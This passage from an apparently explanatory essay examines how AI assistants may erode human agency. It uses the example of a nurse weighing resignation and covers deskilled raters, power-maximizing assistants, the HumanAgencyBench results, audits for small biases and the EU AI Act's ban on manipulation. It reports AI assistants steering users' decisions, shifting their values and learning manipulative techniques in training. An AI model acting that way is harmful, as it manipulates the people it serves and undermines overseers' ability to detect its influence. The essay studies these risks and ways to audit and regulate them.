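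Waiting also doesn't help if people have lost the skill to judge the assistant's work. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where AI marks up every scan. Junior radiologists learn to notice what it marks, while senior ones get out of practice and catch fewer of its errors. The doctors confirm its suggestions, and it learns from their confirmations. Some of the ratings therefore need to come from people who worked without the assistant's help.

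Heitzig and Potham would avoid ratings by training an assistant to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They hypothesize that such an assistant could be both useful and safe without knowing what anyone wants. They argue that it would have reasons to communicate well, follow instructions, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. It would also have no direct reason to change people's goals to ones that are easier to satisfy, because its score covers all possible goals, not just the ones people have.

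An assistant like this would still favour some choices over others. Suppose the nurse could reach any of eight goals if she stayed in her job, including resigning later, and any of six if she resigned now. Her power would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits if she stayed and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits if she left, so the assistant would favour staying, even if she had never wanted the two goals that leaving rules out. It might also favour renting over buying a house, and staying single over marrying. Yet most people make some commitments partly to close off the alternatives. A developer could instead use the measure only to make the assistant warn people before they take a step that is hard to undo. The nurse would then learn that the hospital might not take her back, and decide for herself how much that mattered.

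### Tests of single replies and of many users

Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published HumanAgencyBench in 2025 to test how well assistants support people's control over their own lives. They used language models to write thousands of requests and to score the answers on six points:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding attempts to change the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
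- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

The 20 models tested offered low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values, a serious weakness that a single overall score would have hidden. More capable models didn't consistently do better. The ranking is out of date, but the six points are still a useful checklist. On this test, the recommendation to the nurse would presumably lose marks for making an important decision on her behalf, while the reply with questions would do well.

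A test of single replies can't detect influence that builds up over months, and a test with simulated users can't show how an assistant affects people's lives. Ratings of real conversations can capture some of what these tests miss. Besides the three kinds of distortion that Sharma and colleagues counted, Anthropic rates four factors that could make them worse: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, reliance on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. These ratings distinguish someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who hands over every decision, even though a single message from each might look the same.

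Even a careful reading of one conversation can miss a small bias that affects the assistant's answers to everyone. Askell and colleagues note that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Suppose a million people a year ask an assistant whether to leave their jobs, and its bias raises the share who resign from 20% to 22%. That is 20,000 extra resignations a year, but the chance that the bias changed any one user's decision is only 1 in 50, and no transcript would show whether it had.

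An audit could find such an effect by comparing groups. The company would randomly give 10,000 consenting users the usual assistant and another 10,000 a version that makes the best case for both sides, then ask everyone six months later what they did. With groups this large, a gap of two percentage points is about three and a half times the typical error from chance, so the audit would very probably detect it. To look for preference shifts too, the company could ask both groups to rank security, income and free time before they start and again after a break from the assistant. Someone outside the company should see the results, since the company may profit from any effect the audit finds.

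### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. To fall under the ban, a system must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

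Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, a system can fall under the ban even if its makers never intended it to manipulate anyone, for example if it learned manipulative techniques during training. Open persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains legal. If the recruitment agency's assistant deceived the nurse into resigning and she couldn't pay her rent as a result, the ban could well apply. An honest recommendation to resign would not break the ban, even if it turned out to be bad advice.

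The ban concerns distorted behaviour. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) responded to a draft with very similar wording and argued that the law should also forbid systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. They point out that a system might change what someone wants now and affect what they do only much later. If an assistant wore down the nurse's concern for security over a year, a regulator might have no decision to examine until she resigned the year after, perhaps without consulting the assistant.

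The gap is real, but the proposal would be hard to apply. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something", which covers passing moods as well as settled values. A court would also need some idea of what the nurse would have come to want without the assistant. The present ban raises a similar question about what she would have decided, but that question is easier to answer for one resignation than for a gradual change in her values.

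Franklin and colleagues also propose a standard for informed decisions that would be useful even without a wider ban. A person should understand the decision, have accurate information, be free from manipulation and understand how the AI system is influencing them. The nurse would meet the last condition only if she knew which choice the assistant tended to favour and how often people who asked it the same question later resigned. The company could tell her both if it had carried out the audit.
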